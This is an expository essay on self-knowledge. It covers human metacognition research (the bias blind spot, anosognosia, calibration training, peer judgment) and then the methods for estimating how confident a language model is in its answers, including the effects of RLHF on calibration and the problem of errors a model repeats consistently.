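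Mandel and colleagues' first experiment makes that explanation less likely. They used the same 14 biases but gave participants a short ability test instead of relying on reported scores, and found a correlation of 0.20 between ability and the bias blind spot. They found the same correlation in their second experiment, which used a mixture of social and reasoning biases. On average, people in the first experiment rated others about half a point higher than themselves on a seven-point scale. For someone two standard deviations above average in ability, a correlation of 0.20 implies a gap of about 0.9 points.

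It isn't clear, though, whether ability changes how people rate themselves or how they rate others. In the first experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased than less able people rated themselves, but both rated others about the same. In the second, more able people rated themselves the same as less able people did, but rated others as more biased. They were also less prone to three of the six biases that Mandel and colleagues measured directly, but this did not explain their larger bias blind spots. Each person did only one short task per bias, too little to measure an individual's bias reliably, so some of these people may have rated themselves accurately.

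### Whether the wording produces the effect

In Mandel and colleagues' first experiment, participants gave the average survey respondent a mean rating of 4.73 and themselves 4.20, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Mandel and colleagues doubt that this reflects a failure of self-insight. Before rating a bias, participants read a statement that people show it. They reasonably assume that the statement is true and that the researchers want them to use it, so they apply it to the average respondent. The statement doesn't mention them in particular, so they rate themselves on whatever else they know.

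This account predicts that most people will rate others above the midpoint of the scale, and that ratings of others will vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, while only 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Mandel and colleagues conclude that the wording of the task explains the pattern better than the other accounts they tested.

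However, both predictions also follow from rival accounts. Some people are more biased than others, so even participants with perfect self-knowledge would vary more in their ratings of themselves than in their ratings of the average respondent, who is the same for everyone. And if people see more bias in others than in themselves, for any reason, more of their ratings of others will tend to fall above the midpoint.

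Seven of the descriptions attribute the bias to "some people", while six others open with a flat claim about people in general. If participants were repeating what they had read, they should have rated others higher after the flat claims. The average rating of others was 4.78 after "some people" and 4.72 after the flat claims, and the gap between others and self was about half a point in both cases. The two sets cover different biases, and some of the "some people" descriptions go on to generalise, so the comparison is far from decisive. A proper test would give different participants different wordings of the same bias, which Mandel and colleagues did not do.

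Better evidence comes from Pronin, Lin and Ross, whose participants rated their parents about as low as themselves in susceptibility to bias. The descriptions of the biases single out neither the participants nor their parents, which could explain both ratings. The introspection account has trouble explaining the rating of parents, since nobody can look inside a parent's mind. But people may simply think well of their parents.

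A claim about people in general is evidence about oneself. If a doctor tells a woman that most people in her town have had a certain virus, she should conclude that she has probably had it too, unless she knows something that sets her apart. Mandel and colleagues' participants mostly did not apply a general finding to themselves in this way. At the end of the first experiment, they read that 70–80% of people rate themselves better than average on qualities they value. When asked how their own ratings would compare with objective measures, 58% said their ratings were neither too flattering nor too harsh, and only 19% said they were too flattering.

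The wording could still have led people to rate others too high while rating themselves correctly. A seven-point scale from "not at all" to "very much" can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows which number corresponds to a given amount of bias.

### Anosognosia

Some people are unaware even of their own paralysis, which is much easier to check than bias. In anosognosia, a brain injury leaves a patient unaware of a disability it caused. The condition is best known from strokes in the right half of the brain that paralyse the left side of the body. When a doctor asks such a patient to raise her left arm, she might say that she has raised it, or that it is tired, while it lies on the bed in plain view. Many other patients with equally severe paralysis know they are paralysed, so paralysis alone does not explain the lack of awareness.

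People can also lose their memory with or without being aware of the loss. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, knew that something was wrong with his memory. Many people with Alzheimer's disease, however, insist that their memory is fine.

Monitoring can also fail while some of the ability survives. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the brain say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can point to objects there far more accurately than chance. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the object-level still has the information, but monitoring doesn't carry it to the meta-level.

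A patient may admit to one serious disability and deny another, and unawareness of paralysis is more common after damage to the right half of the brain than to the left. Some patients may deny a disability because it is too painful to admit, but this can't easily explain either pattern. A patient who is unaware of her own paralysis can still recognise a paralysed arm when it belongs to someone else, so her condition isn't an extreme case of the dual burden that Kruger and Dunning describe, in which a person can't see her mistakes because she lacks the skill to recognise them.

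## How people can improve their self-knowledge

People can bring their confidence closer to their results by making predictions and checking them. It is much less certain that this practice makes them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

If self-knowledge were a single skill, the engineer could practise judging her predictions about circuits, which she can check on a test bench within hours, and also become better at judging her predictions about people.

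### One skill or several

Mazancieux and colleagues tested 181 young adults to look for a skill shared across four tasks. Participants recalled which words had appeared together, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added up the numbers in a string of letters and digits shown for one second.

Correlations in metacognitive efficiency ranged from 0.28, between the word-pair and dot tasks, to 0.69, between the general-knowledge and dot tasks. Only the correlation of 0.28 had an interval that included zero. People who knew more facts were no better at judging dots, so a general talent for tests is unlikely to explain the correlation of 0.69.

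These figures depend heavily on the statistical model, which accounts for the uncertainty in each person's score. That uncertainty was large because each task had only 40 questions. When Mazancieux and colleagues correlated the scores directly, the six correlations were between 0.05 and 0.25, and only two were reliable. The model was more accurate than direct correlation in their simulations, but they had not planned to use it when they registered the study.

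The shared skill may also be narrower than it sounds. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that it is a sense of how difficult each item is. The dots and the general knowledge questions both ranged from easy to hard, and someone who notices the hard ones can lower her confidence on them. This would be of little use to the engineer, who saw nothing difficult in telling a colleague about a fault.

Other studies suggest that metacognition in different domains relies on separate skills. Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues (2018), in *Human Metacognition Across Domains*, pooled earlier experiments and found that metacognitive ability correlated between different perceptual tasks, but with no clear correlation between perception and memory. *Intention offloading* reports the same pattern for two perceptual tasks and a memory task.

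*Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source* (Arbuzova, Maurer and Filevich, 2022) added a movement task to visual and memory tasks. Its 40 participants threw a virtual ball by swinging a forearm, then judged the arm's angle at release. When they couldn't see the arm's position on the screen, their metacognitive efficiency in the movement task correlated at 0.46 with that in the visual task and at −0.56 with that in the memory task. The researchers had expected memory and movement to go together, since both rely on information from inside the brain. The −0.56 comes from only 24 people, too few to establish that the correlation is negative, but a strong positive correlation is unlikely.

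The interval for the correlation between vision and memory runs from −0.53 to 0.17 in this study and from −0.03 to 0.60 in the one by Mazancieux and colleagues. A small positive correlation would fit both. Brain imaging also suggests that metacognition is partly general and partly specific to the kind of task. Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018), in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*, analysed scans of 24 people. Some patterns of activity tracked confidence in only one kind of task, while others tracked it in both perception and memory.

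Suppose the engineer's metacognitive efficiency on circuits is two standard deviations above average. If efficiency on circuits and efficiency on people correlate at 0.4, she still has about a one-in-five chance of being below average at judging her own predictions about people. If the correlation is 0.11, as Seow and colleagues found between memory and perception, the chance is about two in five. None of these studies asked anyone to predict another person's feelings, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

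### Feedback on confidence

Training offers a more direct test, because if different tasks share a skill, practising it on one should improve it on the others. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, analysed 61 people who completed ten online sessions. In the first and last sessions, participants judged which of two images was brighter and which of two they had seen before, rating their confidence from 1 to 4. In the eight sessions in between, they each made 2,160 brightness judgments in total, and the software adjusted the difficulty to keep them right about 75% of the time. After every 27 judgments, 29 of the participants earned points for how well their confidence had matched their accuracy. The other 32, the control group, earned points for the level of difficulty they had reached.

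Carpenter and colleagues based the points for confidence on one minus the Brier score, so higher values were better. By the last session, this measure had risen in the trained group and fallen in the control group. The trained group improved about as much on memory, which nobody had practised, as on brightness. Their metacognitive efficiency also rose, but the data were inconclusive about whether that gain carried over to memory.

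A better Brier score doesn't require better insight. The scoring treated a rating of 1 as 0% confidence, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%. For someone who is right 75% of the time and never varies her rating, it gives:

- Always "2": 1 − (0.75 × 0.67² + 0.25 × 0.33²) = 0.64
- Always "3": 1 − (0.75 × 0.33² + 0.25 × 0.67²) = 0.81

A participant who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones can still gain 0.17 by raising her confidence ratings one step. Participants' confidence jumped in the first training session, and anyone who kept giving higher ratings would have scored better on memory too. Carpenter and colleagues recognised this problem, but replied that metacognitive efficiency had also risen, and that higher confidence alone did not raise it in their simulations.

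Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Metacognitive Improvement* (2022) and found that efficiency had risen abruptly when training began. Between the first training session and the last, the trained group improved no more than the control group. Rouy and colleagues attribute the abrupt rise to two changes introduced with the training: participants began to earn rewards, and the meaning of the rating "1" changed. In a task with two answers, "very low confidence" naturally means a guess, but the trained group learned that it meant they were certainly wrong. People rarely feel certain that they are wrong, so they would stop using the low ratings. Rouy and colleagues argue that this can raise measured efficiency without any gain in insight.

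They then repeated the training with rewards in every session and a scale that ran from 50% to 100%. Efficiency did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The sample was only 18 people because the researchers had planned to stop once the evidence was strong enough, and it was at the first check. They also reused the original control group. Their results are a good reason to doubt the original finding, but they are too limited to show that such training never works.

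Telling people whether their answers are right doesn't seem to improve their discrimination either. In *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, Haddara and Rahnev (2022) gave about half their participants this feedback after every visual judgment. One experiment tested 443 people on a single day, and another had 75 people make 500 judgments a day for a week. Feedback improved neither people's performance nor their meta-d′. It did improve their calibration by bringing their average confidence closer to their ability. They conclude that people use feedback to adjust their strategy, such as how readily they give a high confidence rating.

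### Predicting a score and then seeing it

Better calibration alone may improve a decision. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) studied when people choose to set a reminder. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but some circles briefly showed a colour, which meant they had to go to a different edge when their turn came. People could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each of these circles they moved correctly, or park the circle beside the correct edge as a reminder and earn between 2 and 9 points. Someone who remembers 60% of the circles averages 6 points a circle from memory, so if she never fails with a reminder, she should use one only when it is worth more than 6 points. If she underrates her memory, she will use reminders too often.

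In the first experiment, 164 people did five practice rounds from memory. Half of them predicted their score before each round, then learned their real score and whether they had overestimated or underestimated themselves. When all participants later predicted their scores for the main task, those who had received feedback were off by 16 percentage points on average and the others by 26. The feedback group also used reminders more sensibly, switching to them about 0.8 points too early on average, compared with 1.6 for the others.

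The second experiment split 416 people into four groups to find out which part of the training worked.

| During practice | Average error in predicted score (percentage points) | Average error in when to use reminders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 25.4 | 2.42 |
| Predicted their scores | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| Predicted and saw their scores | 17.5 | 1.86 |
| Predicted, saw their scores, and read whether they had over- or underestimated | 19.4 | 1.99 |

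Predicting a score and then seeing it reduced both errors, but predicting alone did not significantly reduce either. The extra statement added nothing, perhaps because people could work out for themselves what it told them. No group saw its scores without predicting them first, so the experiment doesn't show that the predictions were necessary.

The table shows the size of people's errors regardless of direction, which was not the main measure Ngai and Gilbert had registered. They had planned to test whether average underconfidence and average overuse of reminders would shrink, and neither did in the second experiment. Ignoring direction makes sense, since good training should raise some people's confidence and lower others', but the result needs another test. In an earlier study with nine practice rounds, Engeler and Gilbert found that people got better at estimating their scores but not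 at choosing when to use reminders. Those participants had no financial reward for choosing well.

### Training forecasters

Forecasters can practise on thousands of predictions with definite outcomes. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people make 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and gave them detailed feedback after each one. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the gain came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. This fits the pattern Rouy and colleagues found in the brightness data. People seem to learn quickly how to use a confidence scale, and further practice adds little.

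Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested much shorter training in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*. Over four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and conflicts. Those who took a course of less than an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't. The course taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before, so some of the improvement may come from better reasoning about politics rather than better self-knowledge.

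### What other people can see

The engineer can score her predictions only if she finds out what happened, and her colleagues often know that before she does. In *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010), Simine Vazire proposed the self-other knowledge asymmetry model to explain when others know someone better than she knows herself. The answer depends on two properties of the trait being judged. A person should be the best judge of her own traits when they are hard to observe, as anxiety can be, because she has access to her feelings. Others should be better judges of highly evaluative traits, which people care a great deal about having or not having, because their own self-image isn't at stake.

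Vazire tested the model on 165 people. Each person rated themselves, was rated by four friends and up to four strangers, and then took a series of behavioural tests. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety, while friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. People did about as well as their friends and even strangers at judging traits related to extraversion, which are easy to see.

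Carlson, Vazire and Oltmanns (2013) later tested the model on 991 adults aged 55 to 65. People's own ratings were the better guide to personality disorders that mainly involve distress, while ratings by a relative or friend were better for those that mainly involve hostility or disregard for others. These results fit the model, though the researchers measured the disorders partly by asking the same people.

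Self-ratings and peer ratings also differ in how well they predict behaviour. Vazire and Mehl (2008) recorded short sound samples from people's lives over four days. Close friends and relatives predicted everyday behaviour as accurately as the people themselves did, and each often knew something the other didn't. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), a set of meta-analyses covering 44,178 people, found that personality ratings by others predicted academic and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

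The engineer's colleagues should be able to judge this weakness well, because its effects show in their behaviour and few people like to think of themselves as tactless. But none of these studies measured how well people foresee a reaction. Only the engineer knows whether she expected a remark to hurt someone, though her colleagues can tell her that it did.

### A procedure for finding a blind spot

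The engineer could therefore combine her own record with her colleagues' views. Some evidence supports most of the steps below, but it comes from other tasks. All of the engineer's scores in this example are invented.

The engineer starts by writing down a specific prediction with a probability, such as "Martin will correct the design and still ask me for advice this month: 85%". This is easier to check than "I'm good with people", and writing it down means she doesn't have to rely on memory. When Ngai and Gilbert asked participants to recall their earlier predictions, they remembered them as closer to their actual results than they had been, by about 5 to 9 percentage points on average. The engineer also asks a colleague who hasn't seen her predictions to record the outcomes, because she might otherwise interpret Martin's silence as gratitude. Before she begins, she decides what would count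 as a bad score, since people tend to find fault with a test after they do badly on it.

She then scores each domain separately. After three months, she has made 40 predictions about whether a circuit will pass its test and 40 about whether a colleague will take a criticism well. She gave 20 of the circuits a 95% chance of passing, and 19 passed. She gave the other 20 a 5% chance, and one passed. For colleagues, she put the chance of their taking the criticism well at 85% every time, and they did so 26 times out of 40.

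| Domain | Average prediction | Actual rate | Her Brier score | Brier score from the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 50% | 50% | 0.048 | 0.250 |
| Colleagues | 85% | 65% | 0.268 | 0.228 |

The last column shows what she would have scored by giving the actual rate as her prediction every time. Lower scores are better, so her knowledge of circuits helps her a great deal, but her predictions about colleagues score worse than a single fixed number would. The comparison is slightly unfair because she learned the 65% only afterwards. She can use that rate as a standard fixed in advance for her next 40 predictions.

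She also noted each time whether anyone else was present. In private, 17 of 20 colleagues took the criticism well, the 85% she had predicted, but only 9 of 20 did in front of others. If 85% had been right there too, a result that bad would be extremely unlikely. But she shouldn't divide her record too finely. Even if 50 predictions of 85% were well calibrated, splitting them into ten groups of five would leave about a one-in-four chance that at least one group had three or more failures.

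Next, she asks four colleagues how many of her last ten criticisms in meetings went down well. They answer 3, 4, 5 and 8, while she would have said 8 or 9. She asks for the answers in writing, through someone who removes the names, because people are often too polite to give bad news in person. She also asks everyone separately. If each colleague's rating correlates with the truth at r, and any two colleagues' ratings correlate with each other at s, the average of k ratings correlates with the truth at:

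r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)s)

If each colleague's rating correlates with the truth at 0.3, and any two colleagues' ratings correlate with each other at 0.3, the average of four ratings correlates with the truth at 0.44. If the colleagues talk it over first and the correlation between their ratings rises to 0.8, the average of four correlates with the truth at only 0.33.

The last step is a rule for when to consult someone. She can't rely on feeling unsure, because she was just as confident in public as in private. The rule has to depend on something she can see: "If I'm about to criticise someone's work and other people are in the room, I'll wait and ask Priya first." Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans in this "if X happens, I will do Y" form and found that they helped people considerably to reach their goals. She should choose Priya because Priya's own predictions about the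 team have scored well, not just because Priya seems confident.

Suppose asking Priya takes 15 minutes, and the engineer loses five hours of cooperation when she offends a colleague. Asking is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of offence by more than 0.25/5, or 5 percentage points. Since 55% of the engineer's criticisms go badly in public and 15% in private, Priya would need to prevent about one in 11 of the bad reactions in public, but one in three of those in private.

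The engineer should keep scoring her criticisms after she moves them to private meetings, because the ones she made in public may have differed from the private ones in ways other than the audience. If only 9 of the next 20 go well, the audience probably wasn't the problem, and she will have to look at what she says.

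## How a language model estimates whether its answer is right

The engineer needed three months of records to learn how reliable her predictions were, whereas a language model computes numbers that bear on its reliability every time it answers. Researchers have six main ways to estimate confidence from these numbers or from the model's text, and the estimates often differ even for the same short answer.

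To compare the methods, suppose a user asks a model who the third president of the United States was. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses this question as an example. The right answer is Thomas Jefferson. The model's figures for this question are hypothetical.

### The probabilities of the output tokens

A model computes a probability for each token, or word fragment, that it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. If "Thomas" has a probability of 0.42, and "Jefferson" has 0.98 once "Thomas" is there, the answer "Thomas Jefferson" has:

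0.42 × 0.98 = 0.41

But 0.41 is the probability of that exact wording. Suppose the model also gives 0.30 to just "Jefferson", 0.20 to "John Adams" and 0.09 to "James Monroe". The total probability for Jefferson is then 0.71, although the chosen answer gets only 0.41. Long answers also look less certain than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), researchers usually adjust for length. *CLSGen* (2026) notes that the probability also depends on how the model splits words into tokens.

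Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording because each answer can be a single token. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options with letters and tested base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, predicting text. In the largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the probabilities given to answers were close to how often those answers were right. Calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", which the models chose too rarely.

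This calibration is a by-product of learning to predict text. The training penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average when the probabilities match the actual frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are also well calibrated on the meanings of their answers, when different wordings of the same answer are counted together.

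Token probabilities are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first, because the answer may only repeat a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied this in Qwen3, a family of open models that can run with or without written reasoning on the same parameters. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals, including the answer's token probability and the agreement among repeated answers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, token probability had a positive weight without reasoning and a negative one with it. Althoubi concludes that with reasoning on, higher confidence at the answer token predicts a wrong answer. The negative weight doesn't establish this, because it may only mean that higher token probability predicts error among answers with equal agreement.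 In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative both with and without reasoning.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Work on self-evaluation usually starts from a method by Kadavath and colleagues. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability the model assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True), is its confidence in the answer. Suppose P(True) is 88% for the answer "Thomas Jefferson".

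Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. On short questions, showing the model five of its own attempts also helped. A model may rate "James Monroe" as plausible when it sees only that answer, but as less plausible when two of its other attempts are "Thomas Jefferson".

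This method's weakness is that the same model produces the answer and judges it. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of all sizes could judge smaller models' answers more easily, perhaps because a model's own mistakes seem plausible to it. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) later confirmed on four newer models that P(True) separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance, but found it weaker than classifiers trained for the purpose.

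### Predicting before answering

The same 2022 work introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model computes from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues generated 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 were right, the target for that question was two thirds. They added an output to the model and trained it to predict the target. Suppose this output gives 65% for the question about the third president.

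On new trivia questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On arithmetic it was 0.93, though the predictor had trained only on trivia. On a story-completion task it was just 0.61, and the predictor gave low scores to nearly everything. Adding that task and two others to the training raised the area for story completion to 0.85. The predictor's scores rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, as they should.

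Kadavath and colleagues admit that the predictor may partly learn which questions are hard for any model. But when they compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Later work suggests training is essential here. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They scored the methods by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising solvable and unsolvable problems. Untrained methods that used only the problem scored at most 0.57, while the minimum token probability in a finished answer scored 0.76. An answer contains information that the question does not, such as a step where the model had several likely continuations.

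### A percentage stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model for the percentage chance that its answer is right. Anyone can do this with any commercial product, because it requires no access to the model's internal numbers. But the model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its output, so the percentage need not match the probabilities behind the answer.

Models use few of the available numbers when they rate their confidence. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Dai in which over 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values. A scale from 0 to 20 improved metacognitive efficiency. Efficiency was roughly 0.62 to 0.92 with stated percentages and about 0.85 to 1.05 in a separate study that used token probabilities. The two studies tested different models, so the method may not explain the whole difference.

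Stated confidence still contains useful information. In tests by Servajean and Servajean, confidence ratings from GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 separated right answers from wrong ones on all three tasks, though always less well than the evidence allowed. However, Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that these ratings mostly reflect how firmly a model is committed to its answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, changing the prompt does not reliably fix overconfidence.

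### Agreement among repeated answers

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In ten attempts it might write "Thomas Jefferson" four times, "Jefferson" three times, "John Adams" twice and "James Monroe" once. Seven of the ten answers name Jefferson, so the confidence in that answer is 70%. Researchers call this method self-consistency and usually take the most common answer as the final one.

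A related measure, semantic entropy, first groups the answers by meaning, often with a second model that checks whether each answer implies the other. It then computes how spread out the groups are:

Entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of answers in a group. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28, while grouping the two wordings of Jefferson together gives 0.80. If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be zero.

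Both measures depend on a model giving varied answers when it doesn't know the right one. Models often do, but they can also repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding on multiple-choice questions, in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Part of the agreement had come from the position of an option in the list. The method also takes more computing, with ten answers requiring about ten times as much as one.

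### A classifier trained on the model's activations

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record the activations at the last token of many answers, label each answer right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The probe can then estimate the probability that a new answer is right.

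Tan and colleagues found that probing is often the most accurate method, but it needs labelled examples and access to the model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. A probe can also learn a pattern that holds only for the questions it was trained on. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information in its answers or that the model's self-reports come from introspection.

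### How far the methods agree

For the answer "Thomas Jefferson", the token probability was 41%, the prediction before answering 65%, agreement 70%, P(True) 88%, and the stated confidence, say, 95%. Someone who accepts only answers above 80% would accept this one using P(True) or the stated confidence, but reject it using any of the other three. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. For example, a model can give one wording a probability of 41% and still answer correctly seven times in ten, because other wordings can also be right.

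Recent comparisons favour signals that use a finished answer, but Yang and colleagues got slightly better results from a model trained to predict its success in advance. On the same mathematics problems, that model had a macro F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities in a single answer. Using five answers per problem made little difference, with scores of 0.78 for self-consistency and 0.75 for semantic entropy.

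Althoubi compared twelve signals on eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that agreement was the strongest. A formula that combined six signals did no better than agreement on new kinds of question. Giving confident answers more weight in a majority vote was not reliably better than counting every answer equally in any of 280 tests, mainly because the two methods picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. Althoubi did not test stated percentages, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* says can help when combined with sampling.

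Output length alone was a strong predictor of whether a model's answer was right on open-ended mathematics, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.97. Models tend to write more about problems they find hard. Length was much less useful on multiple-choice questions. Counting expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" and "wait", seemed to work well for one model, but the count was no better than chance after Althoubi removed the effect of length. Any method for detecting a model's doubts should therefore have to outperform a simple token count.

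Lucky guesses also limit how well a signal can separate right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of a set of science questions right, with four options each. If it could answer some questions and picked at random on the rest, it could answer only about 18%, and more than half of its right answers were luck. No signal could separate those lucky answers from the wrong guesses, so the area under the ROC curve could not exceed 0.735. Agreement reached 0.605, which is weak but almost half of the way from chance (0.5) to that limit.

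### How preference training affects calibration

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in two main steps. The first is instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of requests with good responses. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train a reward model to predict their preferences. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

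RLHF can turn a mild preference into near certainty. In the usual mathematical account, training balances a high reward against staying close to the original model, and a setting called β determines how much closeness counts. For two possible answers, the ideal result is:

Odds after training = odds before training × (odds that raters prefer the answer)^(1/β)

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, raters prefer one of them 70% of the time, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.1. The odds after training are (0.7/0.3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives the preferred answer over 99.9% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls this preference collapse. The collapse may be harmless for style, where a developer wants the better response. But if the 70% reflected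 real doubt about a fact, the token probabilities no longer show that doubt.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, where models concentrate their probability on one option whether or not it is right. The paper notes that OpenAI had seen calibration worsen after RLHF in GPT-4.

The damage to calibration is partly reversible. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities a model assigns to the options. With two options, a temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1/2.5, so 99% becomes 86%. The order of the options stays the same, so this fix works only if that order is still informative after training.

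RLHF may not be the main cause of miscalibration, though. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration and that RLHF afterwards had little further effect. The results do not necessarily conflict, since a model that is already overconfident has less calibration to lose. Discrimination seems to decline less than calibration. Liu and colleagues describe Cacioli's comparison of base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 models, in which d′ and meta-d′ were nearly identical and metacognitive efficiency fell only slightly.

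Preference training also affects the confidence percentages a model writes. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on identical responses with either a high or a low confidence score attached. Every reward model gave higher scores to the high-confidence versions. Training on those rewards encourages an assistant to write "95%" however likely its answer is to be right, and models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on all five of the paper's datasets.

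### Errors that a model repeats

Suppose a bridge opened in 1876, but a local history gave the year as 1874 and dozens of websites copied the error. A model trained on those websites writes "1874" with a token probability of 95%. It gives the same year in all ten attempts, and P(True) is 96%. The answer is wrong even though all three figures are higher than they were for Thomas Jefferson.

The model has learned its training text accurately, but in this case the text is false. Base models are calibrated about facts only to the extent that what people write is true. Asking the model to check its answer doesn't help, because the parameters it uses to judge the answer were shaped by the same text. This is the closest analogue in a language model to a human blind spot. Like the wrong rule for compound interest, a learned falsehood produces confident answers, whereas a missing fact tends to produce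 answers that vary from one attempt to the next.

Tan and colleagues measured how well several methods detect errors that a model repeats. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. The areas under the ROC curve below are averages over four models and two question sets, one on science and one on trivia.

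| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. If every repeated error has an entropy near zero, a right answer's entropy can't be much lower. The drops in the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't require them. The probes still detect many repeated errors, so the activations contain some information about errors that the answers don't show.

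Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many that repeated, or slightly more. Mistakes in the answer keys don't seem to explain most of the repeated errors. A model that always gives the right answer to a wrongly marked question would count as repeating an error, but good models would then "fail" on the same questions, and mostly they don't. Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

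That figure also makes it unlikely that widespread falsehoods cause most repeated errors, because models trained on similar web text would then share those errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training could cause them, but they did not test either explanation. Errors like the one about the bridge could be a minority.

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, it makes fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more alike. Althoubi measured the chance that two of a model's wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gives six wrong answers, four of them identical and the other two also identical, 14 of the 30 ordered pairs match, or 47%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on one set of mathematics problems, this chance was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. It rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons,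 across two model sizes and five sets of questions, and the pattern held among problems that were often answered wrong both with and without reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. Repeating a question is therefore less likely to expose the errors that remain.

A second model can help, for the same reason the engineer's colleagues could. Tan and colleagues passed each answer through another model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined its score with the original probe's. For probes trained on the other set of questions, the average area on repeated errors rose from 0.75 to 0.83. A second model would probably not help with the bridge, because its training text would contain the same copied date. Someone would have to look for a source that doesn't depend on the local history, such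 as a newspaper from the week the bridge opened.

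## Whether a model's report about itself comes from looking inward

Suppose a language model writes, "I sometimes invent references." The statement is true, but the model could have produced it in three ways. It may be repeating its training text, which contains many articles about AI systems that invent references. It may be inferring this from its own earlier output, after a user complained about two false references in the conversation. Or its activations may differ when it invents a reference, and the statement may depend on that difference.

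A model's report about itself would be introspective only if it drew on the model's activations. Reports based on training text or visible output can be equally accurate. But training text describes earlier models, so a model that relied on it would keep reporting that it invents references after its developers had fixed the problem. A conclusion drawn from visible output comes too late to prevent the mistake, and anyone who read the conversation could draw it too.

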